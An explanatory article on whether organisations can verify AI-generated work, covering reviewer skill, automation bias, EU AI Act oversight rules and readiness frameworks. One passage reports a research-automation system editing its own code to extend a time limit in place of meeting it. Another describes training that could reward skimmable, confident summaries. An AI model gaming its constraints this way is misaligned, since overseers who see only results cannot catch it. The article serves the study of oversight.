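# Whether organisations have people able to verify AI outputs

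## What it takes to check AI-generated work

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft reports, code, contracts or summaries often ask a person, the reviewer, to check the draft before anyone relies on it. The reviewer's job is verification, which means establishing whether an output is correct and fit for its use. A reviewer can approve a document without having verified anything in it. Companies rely on this arrangement and some laws require it, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Reliability depends on what the reviewer is able to do and actually does, and neither can be judged from a job title.

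### One brief, nine figures

Suppose an analyst has to approve a one-page brief, drafted by an AI model, that gives revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. One of the nine figures is wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a similar brief to ask what it means for AI to save time. Writing it by hand takes ninety minutes. In Lijo's thought experiment, one analyst checks the AI draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. Another skims the draft, finds it convincing and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time but leaves the errors for whoever uses the brief.

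Suppose the wrong figure is one company's second-quarter revenue, and the model copied the year-to-date total instead. Nothing on the page marks the error, so the analyst has to decide whether to check all nine figures, only the few that look odd, or none.

Next the analyst needs evidence from outside the draft, in this case the company's quarterly filing. Asking the model to look again is a poor substitute. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six document tasks typical of regulated finance and found no detectable gain in accuracy when a model re-read its own output against the source and issued corrections.

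The checker must then recognise the error, a skill that is easy to underrate. A second-quarter filing normally prints the three-month and six-month totals near each other, so an analyst who searches the filing for the draft's number will find it even if it comes from the wrong column, and may take that for confirmation. Only someone who knows which column belongs in the brief will see the error. Lijo's other examples of wrong figures require different skills. A careful comparison is enough to catch transposed digits, but catching a margin with the wrong numerator requires knowing how to calculate an operating margin.

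Finally the analyst has to reject the draft or correct it, and then check the correction.

### Four things that can be missing

An analyst can miss a wrong revenue figure for different reasons. One is a lack of verification skill, the task-specific ability to tell a particular kind of error from acceptable work. Without it, the analyst can open the right filing, look at the right line and still approve the wrong figure.

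Another is a lack of cognitive engagement, meaning active reasoning about the content. The analyst knows how to read a filing but does not open it. An experiment by Lijo separates this from skill unusually clearly, although the checker was an AI model, so the result is not direct evidence about people. Lijo told the model that 3% of the drafts contained an error when the true share was 30%. The model then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. When Lijo stated the true rate, none survived. The model was able to correct the errors throughout. Across all versions of the test, it corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked at a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it never looked at such a line.

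A skilled and willing reviewer may still lack the time or information to check AI-generated work. If the analyst's quota is forty briefs a day, checking them at Lijo's thirty-four minutes each would take more than twenty-two hours, while six minutes each would take four hours, so whoever set the quota effectively chose the six-minute review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, reports that reviewers in this position keep approving work and the reported throughput looks normal, but they approve in batches or judge submissions by the author's reputation instead of examining them. A reviewer may also lack the filing itself, or see only a summary of it.

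The last requirement is the authority to reject an output. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, lists the belief that operators always have this authority as a flawed assumption. Operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, and some never had the power to reject its outputs. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues describe such designs as giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

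Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) divide these requirements a little differently. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to authority, while self-control and intentions together make up most of engagement. Separating those two is useful because a person whose mind wanders during a dull shift has a different problem from one who wants to get the brief out before lunch. Their knowledge condition combines skill and information. It helps employers to keep these separate, because training won't help an analyst who has no access to the filing.

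### Looking for something that may not be there

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that someone who can write a brief cannot necessarily check one, or do so in less time. Writers generally know when they have finished, but reviewers have no natural place to stop, because the draft may contain no error at all, and if it does contain one, they can't tell in advance what kind to look for or where. The rewards also differ, because writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may establish only that nothing was wrong. Finding an error creates more work, since the correction needs checking as well.

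Lijo uses a simple model from wartime search theory to work out when a reviewer should stop checking. If an error is present and the reviewer searches steadily, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. With κ at five minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen, so each further minute adds less. A sensible reviewer stops when the expected benefit of another minute of searching is less than the value of that minute. That point depends on how often drafts are wrong and how much harm a missed error does.

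In Lijo's worked case, a missed error takes ten hours to undo and a caught one takes ten minutes to repair. If one draft in ten is faulty, the formula gives about twelve minutes of checking; if one in fifty is faulty, it gives about four. Below roughly one in 120, checking takes more time than it can be expected to save. But reviewers seldom know the error rate. An analyst who believes it is 1% when it is 10% will stop after less than a minute instead of about twelve.

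The model assumes that the work contains at most one error that matters and that the checker could always search for longer. It therefore suits a long contract better than a brief with nine figures, because an analyst who has properly compared all nine with their sources has no figures left to check.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Comparing a figure with a filing is what Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls a bounded check, which confirms an answer with little effort and without reconstructing the work behind it. Osano writes about university mathematics, where the standard example is substituting a proposed solution back into the equation. A student who could never have found the solution can still confirm it this way. Running a test on a piece of code and opening the source that a legal draft cites are also bounded checks.

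An unbounded check has no such shortcut. Osano's examples include deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model for a growth process, and whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Judging these takes about as much competence as doing the work, and Osano thinks it often takes more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Osano argues this last claim without measuring it, but the general point is hard to dispute. Much of what generative AI produces is open-ended text or code, which Mitchell and colleagues observe often has no single correct answer to check against.

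Most real documents need both kinds of check. All nine figures in the brief may be right while the brief fails to mention that one company has just sold its largest division. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that a reviewer can check a fabricated citation against the record but can find an omitted controlling case only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. This is slightly too strong, because a checklist ("has any of the companies sold a business this quarter?") turns some gaps into bounded checks, though only the gaps that somebody foresaw.

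Reviewers may also substitute a quick check for a more demanding one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Passing the tests did not show whether they covered what mattered, which is a more open-ended question.

Whether an organisation can afford to review AI output depends on how much of the work is easy to check and how much requires judgement. Ahuja argues that where checking costs far less than producing, as in copying fixed fields out of a fund document, an AI tool pays for itself even if a person inspects everything. For judgement-heavy work, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so the saving disappears. Confidence ratings for each item can reduce the work by letting reviewers start with the doubtful ones. Ahuja found that without confidence ratings, reviewers had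 to check all of a tool's output. Requiring citations and confidence ratings cut this to 49%, usually while keeping remaining errors within a 1% tolerance. But for summaries of real filings, the kind of work that is hardest to check, the ratings were hardly better than chance at separating right from wrong.

### Complacency and bias

Even an analyst with the skill, time, authority and access to filings needed to check an AI-generated brief may approve it after only a glance if the last sixty were correct. This reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works is called automation complacency.

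Automation bias is a related failure in which people either follow wrong automated advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the firm adds an automated checker that compares figures with filings and highlights mismatches. The analyst might change a correct figure because the checker highlighted it, or miss the year-to-date total because the checker highlighted nothing.

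An analyst can have the skill to spot a wrong figure and still let it reach the client. One way to test for that skill is to give the analyst the same page again, without highlights or time pressure, and mention that one figure is wrong. An analyst who now finds the error already had the skill, while one who still can't find it needs training or a different job.

The worry is much older than generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators in chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automated what they could and left people to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Taking over, Bainbridge argued, calls for more skill than average, because something has usually gone wrong by then. Yet manual skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge of a process develops only through working with it and seeing the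 results. Automation thus removes the practice that its supervisors need. The first supervisors of an automated plant were former manual operators living off old skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. (Whether the same decline follows from using AI is a question about change over years.)

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge also argued that even a highly motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. She noted that requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit does not apply directly to an analyst, who reads at a chosen pace and can take a break. But an approval form with boxes to tick has much the same weakness as the log, because a reviewer can tick them without taking in the work.

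A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects both groups, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and persists despite training and instructions. The review concluded that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both. Its evidence predates today's language models and came from automated systems and decision aids, not from people reading fluent prose. Even so, it counts against the most common remedy, reminding everyone to be careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running AI coding tools, objects that such reminders treat attention "as a personality trait", when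 a reviewer who skims is responding to the effort a proper check would take.

### Catching errors without rejecting everything

A manager who counts only the errors an analyst catches will get a misleading picture of how well the analyst does. For example, four reviewers might each check the same 100 briefs, of which 20 contain a wrong figure and 80 are sound.

| Reviewer | Faulty briefs rejected (of 20) | Sound briefs rejected (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
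|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares figures with the filings | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects half at random, unread | about 10 | about 40 | 50% | 50% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer in the table who rejects everything has the best hit rate despite verifying nothing. If someone then writes each rejected brief by hand in ninety minutes, the firm spends 150 hours writing briefs, the same as it would have without AI.

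Overall accuracy is also an unreliable measure of a reviewer. The reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision on 80 briefs out of 100, against 88 for the one who reads the filings, and the gap would be smaller if errors were rarer. The careful reviewer differs from the other three in rejecting faulty briefs more often than sound ones. The others reject both at the same rate because their decisions have nothing to do with what is in the briefs. A reviewer may also reject a faulty brief over a figure that was correct, so Lijo counted an error as caught only when the checker replaced it with the true value.

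Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing human oversight using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. For example, an analyst whose manager has twice complained about late briefs may want to be nearly certain of an error before sending another one back. The analyst will then report fewer real errors and raise fewer false alarms, even though their ability to detect a wrong figure hasn't changed.

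## What laws and oversight frameworks assume about the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains some of the most detailed legal rules on people who check AI systems' work. It splits the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A bank that buys a tool for scoring loan applicants is a deployer.

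Most of the Act's oversight rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. A tool that drafts earnings briefs would normally fall outside that class. The analyst's firm would then have only a general duty to develop its staff's understanding of AI, and the Act would not require it to have anyone check the nine figures.

### Articles 14 and 26

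Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about design. Under the current wording, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must also enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

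These duties concern what the provider makes possible, so the provider may have complied even if a loan officer reads an on-screen warning about automation bias and then approves forty scores without opening a file.

Under Article 13 the provider must also state the system's expected accuracy, which helps a reviewer decide how long to spend checking. But the figure comes from the provider's own testing, and a bank's applicants may differ from the people in the test data.

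The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The system's logs must identify the people who verified the match, but need not record what they compared. A second reviewer may make the first less careful. Gaube and colleagues worked through the case of a hiring system with two formally designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

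The central rule for deployers is Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. It requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Under an explanatory recital, competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy. Neither passage sets out how a deployer should determine whether a particular person is competent, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight.

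Article 26 seems to require reviewers who are actually competent. On that reading, a bank that appoints an incompetent reviewer breaks the rule even if the reviewer holds certificates. A regulator could fault the bank after the reviewer repeatedly missed errors, but the bank would have had no express duty to test the reviewer beforehand.

### The July 2026 amendment

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. It originally told providers and deployers to do what they could to bring their staff to "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

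Lawmakers explained that a stringent duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones most. The think tank Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) describes the obligation as reframed, which understates the change. The earlier duty required a result, a sufficient level of AI literacy, even if that level was vague, whereas the new one requires only that organisations support its development. A firm could arguably comply by running a sensible course, even if some of its reviewers learned nothing from it.

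The loss matters less for checking AI output than it appears to, because the Act's definition of AI literacy doesn't cover the ability to detect errors. The Act defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, summarises it in much the same terms. An analyst could meet this definition and still not know which column of a filing holds the quarterly revenue.

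The amendment kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed both, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 26 does not yet require any deployer to assign competent overseers.

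These rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that bought a hiring tool in 2026 could stay outside Article 26 indefinitely if the tool's design never changes significantly.

The European Union has also told the Commission, its executive body, to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. The guidelines could settle what "necessary competence" means in practice.

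### Five assumptions

A reviewer who fits the legal description will catch a wrong output only if several other conditions are met. The AI Act addresses some of these by requiring someone to assign a suitable person or provide a suitable tool, but it does not require proof that any of them are met.

| Assumption | What the AI Act requires | Proof or assignment? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can recognise the error | The deployer assigns people with the necessary competence and training | Assignment, with no test of error detection |
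| The reviewer has time and evidence | The deployer gives necessary support; the provider supplies instructions and makes the output interpretable | Assignment, with no minimum time per case |
| The reviewer attends to the item | The provider enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias | Neither |
| The reviewer may reject the output, and will | The deployer gives authority; the provider makes overriding possible | Assignment of authority; nothing on willingness |
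| The reviewer keeps the ability | No specific duty to reassess people | Neither |

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human review can become oversight in name only. Time is the easiest of these to check and the easiest to neglect. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time per file, and a regulator could work out from staffing levels and caseloads whether a bank provides it. Until guidelines specify this, a bank can interpret the phrase as requiring less.

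The Act's treatment of attention assumes that people who know about automation bias will resist it, which older research on automation gives good reason to doubt. A reviewer can describe the bias accurately in a training course and still fall into it soon afterwards.

Reviewers who are allowed to reject an output may still be reluctant to do so. A loan officer with full authority to overrule a score may hesitate if their bonus depends on the number of files closed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that employers remove output targets that discourage scrutiny and keep the reviewer's role separate from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. Article 26 requires neither. In many offices the person who asks the AI for a draft also checks it, so separating the roles would mean changing how the work is done.

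### American, international and British provisions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes a little closer to asking for evidence in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). One of the framework's desired outcomes is that organisations define, assess and document their processes for operator and practitioner proficiency with an AI system's performance and trustworthiness. A similar item covers processes for human oversight. Assessment goes beyond what Article 26 requires, but the organisation assesses its process, so a company could confirm that all its operators had completed a well-designed course without finding out whether any of them could spot a wrong figure.

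ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight of AI systems from the two main international standards bodies, recommends practices but sets no requirements. An organisation that follows it therefore has a better-informed procedure but no certificate that its reviewers catch errors.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision about a person counts as solely automated, and attracts extra safeguards, if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already explained what it expects of such involvement in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. Reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its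 outputs, the regulator may treat the decisions as automated.

The British rule therefore gives an employer that relies on human review a reason to collect evidence of what its reviewers do, which the AI Act doesn't clearly provide. The rule covers only significant decisions about individuals, so it does not apply to an earnings brief. The test is also whether the reviewer was involved, not whether they were accurate, so a loan officer who read every file carefully but missed every error would probably pass.

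### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that the problem goes deeper than the wording of the rules. Green examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some banned decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stressed that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some required meaningful human involvement. In Green's reading of the research, people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. They defer to poor recommendations, overrule good ones, and get little help from explanations.

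The more original part of the argument is that oversight rules can make an algorithm easier to adopt without making it safer. Suppose a city could not persuade its residents to let software decide who loses housing benefit. It adds a caseworker who can overrule the software, and the proposal now looks acceptable. If the caseworker cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, the software still decides in practice, but the city can point to the caseworker when critics object and blame the caseworker when a family loses its home.

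Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show with empirical evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

Green's argument is strongest for judgements with no quick test of correctness, which are also the cases where lawmakers most want a human involved. Much of the research behind it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the official has nothing to compare the score with. The analyst, however, has a filing, and people can probably compare nine figures with their source if they have the time and a reason to do it.

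### AI agents and the overseer's skills

Mitchell and colleagues mainly challenge the fifth assumption, that the reviewer keeps the ability to review. They write about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, and their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The argument is that an agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps stopping to ask for permission. The user, who also has a task to finish, starts approving requests without paying close attention and gradually loses track of what the agent is doing. The agent also takes over work the user needs for practice, the same problem Bainbridge saw in automated plants.

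Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer uses users' approvals as a sign of success when training or evaluating an agent, a tired user's approval counts as much as an alert one's. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later oversight worse. They present this as a risk and do not show it happening in a deployed product.

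Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to explain why agents are hard to supervise even for an attentive person. A person who gives an agent a goal also hands over the choice of method, so a correct-looking result may rest on a step that no expert would accept. One of their examples is a system that the company Sakana AI built to automate scientific research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished result might never learn of this.

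They conclude that to intervene in time, a reviewer must first know what the system can do, observe what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button is of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell when to press it. Their advice to deployers closely resembles Article 26(2), but it explicitly lists time alongside training, authority and expertise in the field.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They also doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, since users rarely study such details closely. Explanations can also be wrong, and no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or make up for appointing the wrong person.

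Their evidence supports concern more than it supports the slogan. Some of it consists of developers' own accounts of losing concentration. An early study also found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing with AI is a different activity from checking its work. An analyst who compares figures with filings every day is still practising a skill, even if it is not the skill of writing a brief. The danger seems greatest where reviewers approve outputs just by clicking, which gives them no practice.

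Mitchell and colleagues don't recommend giving up on oversight either. They want developers to have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They argue that employers should schedule regular work without AI, enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks.

### Oversight that someone designs and evaluates

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still think oversight can work. They define it as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

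By that standard, a named overseer with a certificate proves very little. The definition is also hard to apply, because measuring a reduction in harm requires an estimate of how much harm there would have been without the overseer. If serious errors are rare, an excellent reviewer and an idle one would probably both go a year without an incident.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person must intervene on wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, ideally well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either would separately.

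An analyst's employer would need different evidence for each. For handover, it has to know that the analyst can still write the brief when the tool is down. For error detection, it has to know whether the analyst finds the wrong figure. For synergy, it also has to know how often the analyst changes a correct figure to a wrong one, and how the finished briefs compare with those the analyst or the model would produce alone. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at another, since an experienced analyst might write excellent briefs without the tool but check other people's, or a machine's, carelessly.

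The framework also separates the reasons oversight can fail. To monitor, the overseer needs access to the relevant information and must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, including having the skill, authority and willingness, and a useful action must be available at that moment. An analyst who finds the wrong revenue figure two minutes before the client meeting may meet every condition except the last. These conditions cover most of the assumptions in the AI Act, and an employer can investigate each of them.

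Organisations can also shift much of the burden away from the individual reviewer. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital where a radiologist corrects single AI reports, developers watch for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can require them to retrain the model. The same division would help with the briefs. A colleague who sees every analyst's corrections may notice that the model gets the year-to-date total wrong in the same way every second quarter, which an analyst correcting one total would see as an isolated slip.

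This only partly answers Green. Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation template to four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, and report that it exposed unclear roles and dependencies. They did not test whether the template helped overseers catch more errors. They also concede that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, and that authorities will find it hard to turn legal requirements into testable criteria. Supervising systems of several interacting agents in real time may be infeasible, they add, and they suggest that guardrails set before deployment may have to replace some of that supervision.

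Researchers still disagree about what should happen while there is no evidence that oversight works. Green would bar a government agency from adopting an algorithm until the agency could show that its oversight works. Gaube and colleagues leave open how regulators should respond when effective oversight isn't achievable, and their approach would let a hospital introduce a tool and evaluate the oversight during use. Evaluating oversight during use is easier to defend when a senior radiologist can correct a mistaken report the same afternoon than when a mistake cuts off someone's benefits and that person never appeals.

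## Checklists, maturity models and readiness levels for organisations

Article 26 leaves a bank to judge for itself whether its reviewers are competent. It can do this with a readiness assessment, a structured judgement of whether an organisation or its staff can do a task safely. Some are checklists, while others are maturity models, which place an organisation at one of several levels from improvised to well established.

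MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, describes a typical procedure in the guide to its AI maturity model. An organisation picks an assessment team, the team answers a set of questions, and the organisation then plans how to raise its maturity. Some instruments require documents to support each answer, while others accept a plain yes. Organisations may also use the result to decide whether a project goes ahead. The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs gives each internal request for an AI project eight scores (Defra, *how we score*). If an idea would help many people but the team is not ready, the department comes back to it later.

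Checklists can devote few of their questions to human reviewers. The *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3* from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) has 146 questions, of which seven concern human oversight, 22 concern governance and accountability, and 39 concern use cases and impact. The Australian government's *AI readiness checklist for sponsors, managers and practitioners* includes questions on top-up funding and automated deployment. The content of the questions matters more than their number, since one question about how many errors reviewers catch would be more useful than twenty about policy.

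### Human Readiness Levels

The Human Readiness Levels rate how ready a technology is for the people meant to use it, not how ready those people are. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an American professional body, published the scale in 2021 as *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process*, also known as ANSI/HFES 400. It complements the older Technology Readiness Levels, which engineers use to rate whether a device works.

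A device can work and still be too hard for people to use well. *Applying the HRL Scale to Human-Machine Teaming* (See, 2020) gives the example of the US Army's Stinger missile, which reached the top technology readiness level before the Army fielded it. Firing it took 18 steps, and when soldiers operated it, the probability of a kill was 30% lower than the design figure. The designers had assumed that soldiers would make no mistakes.

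*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) lists the nine levels in the standard's wording. The table paraphrases them and includes one of See's sample questions for each level.

| Level | What the developers have done | A question at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported basic facts about human performance and behaviour | Are they identifying how people might use the system? |
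| 2 | Defined human-centred concepts and guidelines | Have they researched the relevant design principles? |
| 3 | Set requirements for supporting human performance | Have they evaluated ways to divide work between person and machine? |
| 4 | Finished modelling, tests of parts of the task and comparisons of designs | Have they recommended ways to support users? |
| 5 | Evaluated prototypes in simulations of parts of the real task | Have they updated their view of how to divide the work? |
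| 6 | Demonstrated a mature design in a realistic or actual setting | Have they tested the full range of users' tasks? |
| 7 | Verified the design in the operational setting with representative users | Have they verified that the final version meets its human performance requirements? |
| 8 | Verified and approved the complete system in real operations | Have they resolved the problems people had in using it? |
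| 9 | Put the system into successful use and monitored people's performance with it | Are they recording performance data and lessons learned? |

*Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, describes a version of the scale with 74 yes/no questions. Each level also has exit criteria and a list of the evidence needed to show that developers have met them. Managers receive a single number, which helps them decide where to spend time and money.

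Suppose the analyst's firm builds its own tool for drafting earnings briefs. If its developers set a requirement at level 3 that analysts using the tool catch nine wrong figures in ten, they would have to show at level 7 that representative analysts do so, which would be evidence of verification skill. But the developers could instead require only that analysts find the screen easy to read. See explains that the questions cover whether a team has carried out the important evaluations, and Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the standard specifies no process for generating the data behind a rating.

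Even a good result would apply only to the tool and the people who tried it, so the firm could hold a level 9 rating and later hire an analyst who reads the wrong column.

Yalim and Handley adapt the scale to AI by giving every level two exit criteria, one technical and one social. Their example is a model that ranks maintenance jobs by urgency. At level 7, the developers measure the model's accuracy, including its false positives and negatives, and separately run trials with maintenance staff to see how efficiently the model helps them set priorities. They don't measure how often staff notice that the model has ranked a job wrongly, which is what a manager relying on human review would most want to know. Yalim and Handley concede that operators may become complacent once a system is mature, and that fixed checkpoints may not detect this.

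### Describing the overseer

The template from Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, is about the overseers themselves and has no levels. Whoever fills it in describes the task and the AI system, then the people who oversee it and how they do so. The suggested entries for the overseers are competencies, authority, responsibilities and intentions. Other entries cover which signals they monitor and how often, how they decide, and their resource limits.

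For the earnings briefs, an honest manager might write that the analyst can read a quarterly filing, is allowed to send a draft back, must compare all nine figures and wants to finish before the client meeting. The manager would also have to list the quota of forty briefs a day under resource limits. Anyone who read the entries together could see that the analyst cannot carry out the duty as described.

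The underlying framework separates an overseer's capability from the feasibility of an intervention. Gaube and colleagues judge feasibility by factors such as how often the overseer must step in, how much time and mental effort each intervention takes, and the consequences of delay. An analyst who could correct any single brief may be unable to correct the thirty-eighth that day, and more training would not change that.

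The template covers skill directly and time indirectly. It has no separate entry for attention, although the framework discusses lapses of attention as a reason overseers miss things. Nobody has to attach proof, so an entry such as "Can read a quarterly filing" may rest on a test, a job title or a guess.

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, and the Health Foundation, a charity, commissioned the AI Readiness Project for health and care providers. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Shaping Safer AI Adoption*, the project has one document on decision-making readiness, the ability to make an informed choice about adopting a tool, and another on implementation readiness, the ability to put that tool into practice safely.

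The first document is an assurance framework that sorts possible harms into external, financial, operational, service-outcome and workforce harms. It also lists five kinds of risk control: organisational structure, human capital, problem formulation, adoption integration, and evaluation and monitoring. The second document is a checklist for a single tool. With it, a hospital identifies the harms the tool could cause, maps the controls it already has and gets practical guidance on the gaps.

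Reviewers fall mainly under "human capital". For a tool that drafts discharge letters, a careful hospital might take this to mean doctors who can spot a wrong dose in a fluent letter, while a less careful one might count the staff who attended the training session. Both readings are possible because the project team kept the categories broad to suit many settings and technologies. The team has been checking the two documents through a national survey and interviews with providers. These can show whether hospitals find the documents clear and useful, but not whether their staff catch more mistakes.

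### Scoring how teams work with AI

Defra has also drafted a maturity model for software teams that use AI, *The AI-SDLC Maturity Assessment Framework* (SDLC stands for software development life cycle). It has seven levels, from −1 ("Resistant") to 5 ("Transformative"). Its full list of dimensions has 12 technical and five cultural ones, none devoted to people reviewing what the AI produces.

In Defra's *AI Skills Development and Training*, the level 2 question is whether the organisation has formal training programmes for basic AI skills, and the level 4 question is whether AI skills form part of career paths and performance evaluations. Suggested measures include the percentage of relevant staff with AI certifications. A team could do well on all of these even if nobody in it could find a bug in generated code.

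The coding items concern adoption, such as whether AI assistants are part of the team's workflow. One measure in Defra's *AI-Assisted Coding & Development* is the share of AI suggestions that developers accept. A rise in that share could mean that the suggestions have improved or that developers have stopped reading them. Another measure, the change in defect rates for AI-assisted code, is closer to what a manager needs, but it depends on the quality of both the AI and the review, because a better model would produce fewer defects even if the reviewers did nothing.

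Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, come closest to asking whether an organisation will continue to have people who can check AI's work. In March and April 2026 they interviewed eighteen senior practitioners, each from a different organisation, in fields including defence, banking and aviation. From the interviews they built a "health check" with eight dimensions, two of which concern people, and five levels for each dimension.

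| Level | Human oversight posture | Workforce capability sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff accept AI outputs without systematic review | Fewer juniors develop, and expertise collects in senior staff whom nobody is replacing |
| 2 | People step in after a problem appears | Managers acknowledge the risk to skills but do not reduce it |
| 3 | People review outputs at set points before anyone acts on them | The organisation tracks effects on skills and offers some training |
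| 4 | People monitor and step in by exception, depending on the risk | The organisation plans training, redesigns roles and develops validation skills |
| 5 | People set goals and limits, and the AI works within them with little supervision | The organisation has permanent new roles and working ways to renew expertise |

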